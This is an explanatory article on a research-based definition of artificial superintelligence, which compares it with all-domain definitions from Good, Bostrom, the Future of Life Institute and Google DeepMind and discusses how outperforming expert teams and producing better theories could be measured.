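# Artificial superintelligence defined as AI that outperforms teams of expert researchers at making theories and designing new AI models

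## What the definition says, and the definitions it departs from

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI whose abilities go well beyond those of humans. Most writers on the subject use an all-domain definition, which requires the AI to do much better than people at virtually every mental task, from physics to persuasion. The narrower, research-based definition requires it to outperform teams of expert researchers at generating theories and designing new AI models. The same system can count as superintelligent under one definition but not the other.

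### AI models and the people who make them

An AI model is a trained neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question typed in English, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model (an AI model that works with text) has billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, and training, not a programmer, sets their values. A training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts them all a little accordingly, and moves on to the next batch. In symbols, each round replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters together, η is the step size, L is the loss,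 and ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter.

In the first long stage of training, a language model typically learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Later stages reward whole answers, such as those that people prefer or code that passes its tests.

A training recipe consists of the developers' choices of architecture (how the network's arithmetic fits together), data, objective (what the loss penalises) and procedure (such as the order of the stages and the size of the steps). Training twice with the same recipe from different random starting values produces different parameters but usually very similar abilities. Anyone with the recipe, the data and enough hardware can therefore make another AI model of the same kind, but finding a better recipe is a research problem.

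Hardware provides compute, the amount of calculation that a job takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to calculate an output and four more to calculate the slopes. Training an AI model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers also use compute for the many smaller experiments that precede this run, and for running the finished AI model for its users.

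AI R&D is the research and engineering that lead to new AI models. For example, a researcher might suspect that an AI model would learn mathematics faster if the harder problems came later in training. She trains two small networks that differ only in the order of the problems, compares them, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the gain persists, which it often doesn't. An engineer gets the training software to run across thousands of chips without stalling, and someone else writes the tests. Their work produces an AI model and a recipe, along with data sets, software and knowledge about what failed. Some of that knowledge takes the form of theories, which are general accounts of why training works as it does, such as a formula that uses the results of small training runs to predict how well a large one will do.

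### The parts of the research-based definition

The full research-based definition is that an AI is superintelligent if it generates better theories than teams of expert researchers do, and also conceives, builds, trains and tests new AI models better than they do. The wording has no known single author. It specifies two products (theories and AI models), the work involved in making the models, and the humans the AI must outperform.

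The definition joins theories and AI models with "and", so a system has to produce both. A theory explains something and yields predictions, and it can be wrong even when everybody finds it useful, whereas an AI model is a working artefact that can be excellent even if nobody understands why. A program that tried a million variations on a training recipe and kept the best might produce a better AI model than any laboratory has, but it would not meet the definition without a theory to explain the result. A system that wrote profound papers on machine learning but could not complete a training run would also fall short, because it would not produce an AI model.

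The definition doesn't specify what the theories are about, which affects how hard the theory-making requirement is to meet. If they are theories of machine learning only, the whole definition concerns a single field. If they can come from any science, an AI has to beat economists at economics and linguists at linguistics, which brings the research-based definition much closer to the all-domain one.

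Conceiving an AI model means thinking up the recipe. Building covers the software and the data. Training is the run itself, which can last for months, and during which someone has to notice if the loss starts to climb and decide whether to go back to an earlier saved state. Testing means finding out what the finished model can and cannot do, and whether the tests were any good. A system that excels at only one stage does not qualify. For example, if an AI writes code faster and more reliably than any programmer, but people still choose which ideas to try and judge the results, the AI does much of the building but doesn't conceive the model. The definition also requires the AI model to be new, and running a known recipe again with more compute hardly counts as a new design, even though it produces a model that nobody had before.

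The definition compares AI with teams of expert researchers. A team has advantages over its best member because its people divide the labour, catch each other's mistakes and know different things. The definition does not specify how many experts are on a team, or what time, compute and software they have. Any real comparison would have to fix all of these, and the result could depend on them.

### The all-domain definitions

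In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected it to translate languages and perhaps to write good prose and poetry quickly. Because designing machines is also an intellectual activity, he argued that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". The research-based definition covers only two of the many activities in Good's definition, designing AI models and generating theories.

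The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the word "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he used it for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among the fields. The intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

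Because of that exclusion, the research-based definition differs from the all-domain one in more than scope. Bostrom compared his superintelligence with the best individual brains and set organised groups aside, whereas the research-based definition compares AI with teams of experts. An AI could in principle be much smarter than any individual human and still do worse at AI R&D than a laboratory of three hundred people who divide the work among themselves. This is perhaps unlikely for an AI that can run in many copies, but the copies would need compute and a way to coordinate, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require either. The research-based definition also doesn't require a single intellect. A collection of specialised programs that jointly produced better theories and better AI models would meet it, even if nobody could hold a conversation with them.

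In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reworded his definition to cover any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's introductory page *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes this version and stresses the phrase "virtually all domains" because AI systems are already far better than people within narrow domains such as chess.

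The definition reached a much wider public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), requires only that it outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", and omits "significantly". The release also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who signed the statement, as expecting that AI could surpass most individuals across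 most cognitive tasks within a few years, which is a weaker standard still. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, without specifying a range of tasks. These differences matter for a proposed prohibition because AI could outperform people at most tasks long before it outperformed them at essentially all.

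| Definition | Whom the AI must outperform | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any individual human | all intellectual activities | far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | much |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly |
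| Research-based definition | teams of expert researchers | generating theories; conceiving, building, training and testing new AI models | no margin given |

The research-based definition is the only one of the five with no wording about how far the AI must outperform humans. Taken literally, it would count an AI that beat the expert teams narrowly but reliably as superintelligent, whereas Good's definition requires the machine to be far ahead. It also covers the narrowest range of tasks in the table and compares the AI with the strongest human competitors.

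"Super intelligence" is also an official name in the United States for AI of any kind. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave the new term the old one's legal meaning (the full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that meaning is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. A spam filter would qualify, so the official use of the term is not evidence that any system meets either definition of superintelligence.

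### An excellent researcher and a poor negotiator

Suppose a laboratory gives an AI called R the same compute as its best teams, and R produces a recipe for training a model as good as the teams' best with a tenth of the compute. R also explains why the recipe works with a theory that correctly predicts the results of training runs nobody had tried. R does this again the next year, and no team anywhere keeps up. Then the laboratory has R negotiate a contract with an electricity supplier. R reveals how badly the laboratory needs the power, believes a bluff, and agrees to a higher price than an experienced buyer would have paid.

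Under the research-based definition, R is superintelligent regardless of the contract. Under Good's definition it is not, because negotiating is an intellectual activity and some people do it better. Bostrom's 1998 wording excludes R even more clearly, since he listed social skills by name. The later wordings, "virtually all" and "essentially all", permit a few exceptions, and one could argue that haggling over electricity is one of them. But whatever makes R misread a bluff would presumably also hurt it in diplomacy, management, selling and courtroom work, and those are too many to count as a few exceptions.

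It is unclear whether R could exist, but existing programs show that a system can make discoveries without much breadth. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that found more efficient algorithms for tasks such as sorting. Programmers now use such results in real-world code, yet AlphaDev cannot negotiate at all. However, sorting is a small, sharply defined problem that DeepMind's researchers chose, whereas an AI that meets the research-based definition has to choose its own problems. It also has to test AI models that talk with people, and a tester that doesn't understand manipulation will miss some of what matters in those models. So R could be a mediocre negotiator, but it would probably need some understanding of what people want. R might also use its skill at making AI models to train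 one that negotiates well, in which case the definitions might not disagree for long.

### What the narrower test gains and gives up

The main practical advantage of the research-based definition is that one can imagine testing it. Evaluators could give an AI and a team of experts the same goal, compute and deadline, then compare the AI models they produce on problems neither side has seen. The test would be expensive and people would dispute the details, but it would give numerical results for at least the half of the definition about designing AI models. To test an AI against Bostrom's 1998 definition, someone would have to list the fields, decide how many failures "practically every" allows, and find a way to score general wisdom.

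A measurable test can still reward the wrong thing. Good saw this problem in the chess programs of his day. He wrote that a machine might sometimes beat a grandmaster just by using a trap from its store of openings, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gave 1440 essentially different starting positions and made memorised openings useless. An AI system could similarly appear to do original research by reproducing a known method from the published literature in a different form. A fair test would need research problems whose answers are not in the literature. These are harder to find than new chess positions because the examiners don't know the answers either.

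The second reason for the narrower test is that AI research produces more AI. An AI that outdoes the best laboratories at making AI models affects how soon the next models arrive and how good they are at everything, while an AI that outdoes every poet mainly affects poetry. Anyone who wants early warning of rapid change therefore has reason to watch this ability first. The choice of test also matters for rules, because a prohibition that followed the exact wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence* might not cover R, however far ahead R was at building AI, so long as people still beat it at a fair number of other things.

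The definition includes theories for a similar reason, as they are useful far beyond the person who thinks of them. Good used a theorist as his unit when he tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and suggested that a million times as much, a "megakeynes", might not be extravagant for the machine, though he was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative.

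The narrower test leaves out much of what people have hoped for or feared from superintelligence. An AI that could talk anyone into anything, or outplan any general staff, would not be superintelligent under the research-based definition as long as a good laboratory still designed better AI models. R would qualify with no general wisdom at all. This is a serious defect for anyone who worries that machines will outwit people, because the definition does not test for persuasion or strategy, the abilities they see as dangerous. The 2025 statement, which more than 70,000 people have signed, also uses the word in its broad sense, so a laboratory that announced superintelligence based on its research ability could be accurate under the narrower definition and still mislead most of those who heard it.

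## What it means to outperform a team of expert researchers

Suppose an AI works for one week on a training recipe and cuts the compute the recipe needs by 20%. A good researcher would probably achieve no reduction in the same week. With a year she might manage 30%, and a laboratory of three hundred people with a year and ten thousand chips might manage 80%. The same AI result is therefore better than the researcher's work after a week, worse than her work after a year, and far worse than the laboratory's.

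The research-based definition doesn't specify which humans the AI must outperform or with what resources, and until someone does, the claim that an AI outperforms them is neither true nor false. Tools matter as well as headcount and deadline, because many researchers already write code with AI models, and a team without them is easier to outperform. Matching budgets is harder than it looks. A laboratory that pays three hundred people $500,000 a year each spends $150 million on salaries before it buys any chips, and whoever sets up the comparison has to decide whether to allow the same amount for running the AI.

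The winner of a comparison can change depending on how much compute each side uses. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Developers often put several agents together in the hope that the team will do better than one. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment with four AI models, five ways of organising a team and two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. When the researchers gave the team and the single agent equal compute, the single agent was almost always the best option or as good as the best. Most of the apparent benefit of teamwork had come from using more compute. Similarly, an AI that beats human experts while using a hundred times as much compute may have won because of the extra compute.

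### One expert, a laboratory and a field

A comparison with a single expert is the easiest to arrange. Evaluators can give a researcher and an AI the same problem, the same chips and forty hours, then repeat this with other researchers until the average result stabilizes. But one person rarely knows everything needed to build a new AI model. Someone who understands architectures may not know how to keep ten thousand chips synchronized, so comparing an AI with one expert makes sense only for the parts of AI R&D that one expert can do alone. Experts also vary a lot. An AI that outperforms the median researcher at a good laboratory may be well behind the best one, who often matters most because a laboratory needs to have a good idea only once.

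The definition's wording most naturally suggests comparing the AI with a laboratory's team. Such a team has people for every stage of the work, from conceiving the recipe to testing the result. It also has software and records of failed experiments built up over years, much of which is private. If an AI can read the records of the laboratory that runs it, it has an advantage over a rival laboratory's researchers that is unrelated to ability. A person who changed jobs would carry some of the same advantage across. The plural "teams" also leaves unclear whether the AI has to beat a typical team, the best team or every team.

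An AI could outperform every team of expert researchers and still be less likely than their whole field to make a breakthrough. A field's main strength is that its laboratories can try many approaches at once, and only one needs to succeed. Suppose that fifty laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of finding a certain breakthrough this year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An AI with a 10% chance would be five times as likely to succeed as any single laboratory but far less likely than the field as a whole, so replacing the researchers with it would slow the science down.

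### Google DeepMind's bar

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use "ASI" for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. That covers far more than research, but the same comparison also works for the research-based definition. The AI must reliably do better than an imagined group the size of a field, with tens of thousands of experts who coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) of 2010. It should also take less time than the humans, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which gives it a year at most.

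A group of 20,000 people working for ten years puts 200,000 person-years into one problem. The group is comparable in size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, but it is better than either because its members come from the whole human population and it may use whichever arrangement works best, including its best individual alone or a subgroup of the ideal size. If fifty people would do better than 20,000, the AI has to outperform those fifty.

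This comparison is a thought experiment, since nobody could run it as a real one. It places ASI far above AGI, which the paper defines as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper sets the bar this high partly for a practical reason. A single ASI might consist of millions of instances of an AI model working in parallel, and a lower bar would have required saying where an individual ends and a collective begins. The paper concedes that an AI that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between its definitions of AGI and ASI.

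The definition specifies the year 2010 because human performance depends on tools. People with better computers, better textbooks and AI assistants can do more than people without them, so if an AI simply had to beat "humans", the standard would rise with every advance in AI. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans may use any technology they can invent. Humans could then reach ASI level at any task by first building an ASI and asking it to do the task, so no system could ever count as superhuman. Fixing the date prevents this. Genewein and colleagues judge that even tens of thousands of experts, starting from what the world had in 2010, could not build an ASI and use it to solve the problem within ten years.

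A fixed date suits a problem in pure mathematics better than it suits AI R&D, which depends heavily on computing hardware. The fastest supercomputer of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, managed about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the example in the previous section, would have taken it more than seventy years. If the experts have to design new AI models on machines like that while the AI uses today's, the AI could win by a huge margin without being any better at research. To use this comparator in the research-based definition, one would have to give the experts the same hardware as the AI, though they could still work without AI assistants, as in 2010.

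### The human obsolescence test

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that doesn't depend on a date, which they call "human obsolescence". It compares an AI working alone with the same AI working with a large group of humans on the same task. If the two perform virtually identically in general, the humans add nothing, and the AI is an ASI.

It sets a higher bar than their main definition, for a reason that is easy to reconstruct. A sensible group that works with an AI can always ignore the AI, or step aside and leave the task to it, so the combination should do at least as well as the better of the two:

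score(AI + humans) ≥ the larger of score(AI) and score(humans)

If humans and AI together score no higher than the AI alone, the AI must be at least as good as the humans. But an AI can be better than the humans and still benefit from their help. An AI might produce recipes ten times as efficient as a laboratory's, while the laboratory's researchers, working alongside it, raise that to twelve times by spotting an occasional blunder. That AI easily outperforms the laboratory but fails the obsolescence test. The authors think this test could set a much higher bar than their own if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the range of superintelligence.

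They rejected the test because they thought it would wrongly suggest that people had become obsolete. Even if humans could no longer contribute any thinking to what a powerful ASI does, humans would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. This objection is more to what readers would infer from the test than to the test itself, and a different name might have partly addressed it.

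For AI R&D, a laboratory could run the test by comparing its AI working alone with the same AI working alongside its staff. It would not need to find experts with no knowledge of developments since 2010. However, the comparison measures whether people still improve the AI's results, and they may continue to do so long after the AI outperforms every human team.

### A certain lead and a large lead

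Once evaluators have chosen a team to compare the AI with, they still have to decide what counts as outperforming it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a statistical criterion. It ranks AI systems from simple automation at level 0 to superintelligence at level 5, much as the Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. To reach level 5, an AI must surpass ensembles of human experts in every family of tasks (a domain such as software engineering). Both sides work under identical constraints, including the same infrastructure and price caps, and each piece of work gets a score between 0 and 1.

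For each family, Chojecki takes the AI's lead on every task, averages these leads, and divides the average by its standard error:

m = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the mean lead, s is the standard deviation of the leads across tasks, and n is the number of tasks. The standard error, s / √n, estimates how much the mean lead would vary between sets of similar tasks. The AI passes if m reaches a threshold the evaluators published beforehand. Chojecki's example threshold is 2, which corresponds roughly to the usual 95% standard. If the two sides were equally good, the AI would reach that threshold by chance about one time in forty.

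For example, an AI might lead by an average of 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10. On 100 tasks the standard error is 10 / √100 = 1, so m is 3.0 and the AI passes. On 25 tasks the standard error is 10 / √25 = 2, so m is 1.5 and it fails. The AI's average lead is the same in both cases, but with 25 tasks the evaluators can be less sure that it is really ahead.

With enough tasks, an AI can pass the test with almost any lead. On 10,000 tasks, the standard error shrinks to 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 points is enough. With five tasks, the smallest family that Chojecki allows, the AI would need a lead of about 9 points. The test therefore measures certainty that the AI is better, and a system that passes might be barely better than the experts. That may suit the research-based definition, which names no margin, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks "super" should mean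 a wide gap. Evaluators could address this by choosing a minimum lead in advance, say 5 points, and requiring the mean lead minus two standard errors to exceed it. A true lead of 3 points would then fail however many tasks they added.

Large samples are also hard to collect in research. If one task is a three-month project for a team of ten, 100 tasks take 250 person-years of expert time. The standard error in Chojecki's formula reflects only variation between tasks. If a single ensemble does all the human work, a high m means that the AI would probably beat that ensemble on more tasks of the same kind, but not necessarily that it would beat a better ensemble.

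Requiring a win in every family can fail an AI that is better than the team, because chance affects each result. Suppose the AI's true advantage gives an average m of 3 in each of twenty families. Chance moves m up or down by about 1, so the AI clears the threshold of 2 in any one family about 84% of the time. If the families are independent, it clears all twenty about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). Evaluators would have to run more tasks in each family to keep such an AI from failing by chance.

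Chojecki adds conditions that have little to do with outperforming anybody. For example, the AI's rate of self-improvement must hold steady or rise in at least 80% of the families, and the AI must score at least 0.9 for the work it delivers per dollar. Chojecki also lets evaluators compare the AI with the best automated systems instead of human experts. The standard would then keep rising, because each new AI would have to beat the one before it. Genewein and colleagues used the year 2010 as a fixed reference point to avoid this problem.

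### Why output lags behind headcount

Outperforming a field of 10,000 researchers is less difficult than its size suggests, because the field does less than 10,000 times the work of one person. People in a large field unknowingly duplicate each other's experiments, the most promising ideas go to whoever gets there first, and everyone spends time finding out what everyone else is doing. The number of pairs of people who might need to talk to each other rises from 45 in a group of ten to almost 50 million in a group of 10,000.

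Economists who model research often use an exponent, λ (lambda), to describe how progress depends on the number of researchers. If one researcher produces 1 unit of progress a year, N researchers produce N^λ units, and λ is usually below 1. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 1.4, and doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. Ten thousand researchers produce 10,000^0.5, or 100, times as much as one.

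| Researchers | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 17 | 72 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the table shows how much depends on it. The exponent may also change over time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters of rapid technological growth need to know two things: how fast research effort will grow, and how fast technology will improve people's ability to use more of that effort at once. Email and shared code presumably raised λ for human researchers. The perfectly coordinated group in DeepMind's comparator would have a high λ by construction, which is another reason no real field could match it.

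Some work also has to happen in order. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a post on a personal blog, applies a result that the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 about running programs on many processors. If a fraction σ of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, extra workers can never make the whole job more than 1/σ times faster. When 5% of the job is sequential, the most it can speed up is 20 times. Ten workers finish about 7 times faster than one, a hundred finish about 17 times faster, and the next million can add only about 3 to that figure. This limit is stricter than N^λ, which grows without limit as people are added if λ is positive. In AI R&D, a large training run is a sequential step, because researchers cannot analyse the finished model until the run ends, however many of them there are.

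An AI may avoid some of the diminishing returns from adding researchers by thinking faster. One researcher who does everything 100 times as fast produces 100 times as much, and with λ = 0.5, matching that output takes 10,000 researchers at normal speed. However, faster thinking doesn't shorten training runs. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times as fast.

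### A million copies of one researcher

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system, including organisations, across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. The collective form can include organised groups, which his 1998 definition excluded, but only if they far outperform existing ones.

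A laboratory might run a million copies, at human speed, of an AI that is only as good at AI research as one human expert. No copy would have quality or speed superintelligence, so the million could qualify only as a collective superintelligence. Under the research-based definition, whether they qualify depends only on what they produce, regardless of the form.

By the arithmetic of the previous pages, whether a million copies of an AI outperform a human field depends on how well the copies work together compared with people. Suppose the field has 10,000 experts and an exponent of 0.5, and so produces 100 units a year. If the copies work together as well as humans do, they produce 1,000 units, which is ten times the field's rate and the factor that Genewein and colleagues ask for. If the copies' exponent is 0.25, they produce 32 units, which is less than the field but more than the 17 produced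 by a human laboratory of 300. The copies match the field when their exponent is one third. There are respectable arguments that copies would work together better than people, and others that they would work together worse.

Genewein and colleagues argue that a group of AIs could work together better than a group of people. Developers can copy an AI and everything it has learned, so a laboratory that trained one specialist could have a thousand of them the same day. Copies can share experience directly, and copies of the same network can pool the changes that training makes to their parameters. They can also exchange text far faster than people do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in some literal sense talk to every employee, which would remove many of the layers of management in large human organisations. A group could also divide up work that exceeds the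 limits of any one member, such as the amount of text that one AI model can take in at a time. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI. However, this example combines Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence, and a good part of the argument depends on the speed. They also use "human-level" to mean the level of a median human, so the instances would not all be experts in AI research, although they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

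In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. He writes that adding agents increases speed because they can work on many problems at the same time, but that on harder problems the gains often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He plots the gains observed in experiments against those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, and when he extends the curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's AI models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless someone finds a much better way to divide up those problems, which the structure of machine learning problems may not allow.

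One of his figures, carried over from an earlier essay, suggests how small the exponent could be. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, which would make a million copies worth about four researchers. This estimate is too crude to rely on, because tokens are not researchers and better-chosen experiments could produce more progress without any rise in their number. The low exponent may also have more to do with limited computing power than with teamwork. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats limited computing power as a major obstacle to rapid progress in AI software, because it restricts how many experiments can run in parallel. A million copies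 sharing one laboratory's chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Evidence on how AI agents behave in groups is thin and mixed. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that groups of agents improve with size up to a point, after which communication gets harder and the agents can split into camps that interpret the same evidence differently. Teams that combined different AI models also did better than teams built from one. This suggests that a million identical copies would be at a disadvantage, because they would tend to have the same good ideas and miss the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much groups of identical language models can gain from working together, and note that today's AI collectives often owe their efficiency to working in parallel rather than to specialisation.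 The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) calls the analogy with human collective intelligence hollow, because groups of people can also become stupid together.

However, most of the agents in these experiments had probably never been trained to work in teams. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explains that the company now sometimes trains its AI models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. This counts against a strict reading of Naam's argument, although we can't tell from one success how much a hundred agents, or one agent with the same compute, would have achieved. The Understanding AI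 article expects larger swarms to achieve more in a given time only "up to a point", and warns of groupthink.

Naam says that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change, so his essay is better read as an estimate for today's AI models than as a limit on future ones. He is more persuasive on problems that need a new concept, where a million copies of a researcher who lacks the concept might all fail. The people in a human field also lack the concept until one of them has it, but those 10,000 people have different educations and hunches, and identical copies may not. A laboratory could try to give its copies more variety by training them on different material, but they would lose the easy sharing that makes copies attractive.

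## What it means to generate a better theory

A theory is a general explanation of why things of some kind behave as they do, and it lets people predict what will happen in cases nobody has examined. In Newton's theory of the tides, for example, the Moon pulls hardest on the side of the Earth that faces it and least on the far side, so the ocean bulges in both places, and most harbours have two high tides a day as the Earth turns. The same reasoning applies to any ocean on any planet with a moon.

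A harbour master who fits a curve to twenty years of local tide records has a fitted prediction rather than a theory. Her curve predicts next Tuesday's high water much better than Newton's account of the tides, which leaves out the shape of the coast, but it is useless for a harbour without records. An engineer who tries ten thousand blade shapes for a tidal turbine in a simulator and keeps the best one has an optimised design, whether or not she knows why it works. A mathematician who proves that the equations for moving water must have a certain property has a theorem, which is true of the equations even if they describe real water badly.

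Much of what people call scientific discovery by AI is design or proof. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips, which are optimised designs. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict a large training run from small ones, are regularities that researchers found by experiment. Without an explanation, they are closer to the harbour master's curve than to Newton's account. Mathematicians also use "theory" for a body of concepts, such as group theory, that connects many theorems and makes them easier to prove. Most proofs don't lead to a theory in that sense, though some do.

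### How scientists choose between theories

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn named five standards scientists use to judge a theory. It should be accurate, and consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, covering more than the facts it was made to explain. It should also be simple and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new discoveries. Many philosophers add explanation as a separate standard, because a theory can make correct predictions without explaining them.

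A theory's accuracy matters most on data that wasn't used to develop it. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten measurements made at different times, so a perfect fit to those ten is no evidence for the polynomial, but correctly predicting an eleventh measurement is evidence for it.

Statisticians can trade simplicity against accuracy with the minimum description length principle, which favours the theory with the smallest total

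L(T) + L(D | T)

Here L(T) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory T, and L(D | T) is the number needed to record the data D with the theory's help. Most of the bits in L(D | T) correct the theory's errors. Suppose theory A takes 500 bits and needs 2,000 bits of corrections, while theory B takes 1,500 bits and needs 1,200. A is better because its total is 2,500 bits and B's is 2,700. With twice as much data of the same kind, the corrections double, and B is better, with a total of 3,900 bits to A's 4,500. So even when both sides agree on the formula, which theory is better can depend on how much data they have. The formula also leaves out explanation and fruitfulness.

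The standards can conflict. Kuhn's own example was the astronomy that Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543, which put the Sun near the centre and made the Earth a planet. Ptolemy, in the second century, had put the Earth at rest in the middle. Copernicus's predictions of the planets' positions were no more accurate overall than Ptolemy's. His theory gave a simpler explanation of why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy needed an extra large circle to reproduce this, whereas for Copernicus it happens whenever the Earth overtakes Mars. But Copernicus also used many small circles, and calculating a position took about as much work as before. His theory was also less consistent with the physics of the time, which a moving Earth contradicted. The Earth's motion also implied that the stars should shift slightly over the year, and astronomers did not detect that shift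 until the 1830s.

Copernicus's theory was better mainly because it was more fruitful, which nobody could have measured in 1543. Johannes Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses in 1609, and his tables of 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones. Kuhn concluded that the standards for judging theories work as values rather than rules, so two competent scientists can accept all of them and still choose different theories.

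Under a strict rule, an AI's theory might have to match the experts' theory on every standard and beat it on at least one, a test Copernicus's theory would have failed. A looser rule would need a weight for each standard, which the research-based definition does not provide. If fruitfulness counts, evaluators might not be able to judge an AI's best theories until decades after it produced them, unless AI systems also speed up the work that shows whether a theory leads to new findings.

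### Combining old ideas and forming new ones

A better theory may need only a new arrangement of familiar ideas, or it may need a new concept. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody compares an atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an established style of thought, as when a chess player discovers a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries.

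Genewein and colleagues include an "abstraction barrier" among the possible obstacles between AGI and ASI, meaning that systems trained on human concepts may fail to invent new ones. A language model learns to predict text that people have written. Mastering the concepts in that text greatly improves its predictions, but inventing a new concept has no obvious benefit. If the barrier is real, an AI could excel at combining and exploring existing concepts and still never produce a theory that starts from a new one.

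However, a system that also learns from its own trials depends less on human concepts. Chess programs that learn only by playing against themselves have found strategies that contradicted human teaching. This was possible because the rules of chess determine who won. Software that checks proofs can similarly test results in mathematics, and training runs can test them in AI R&D. A system has much less to learn from in a field where experiments take ten years.

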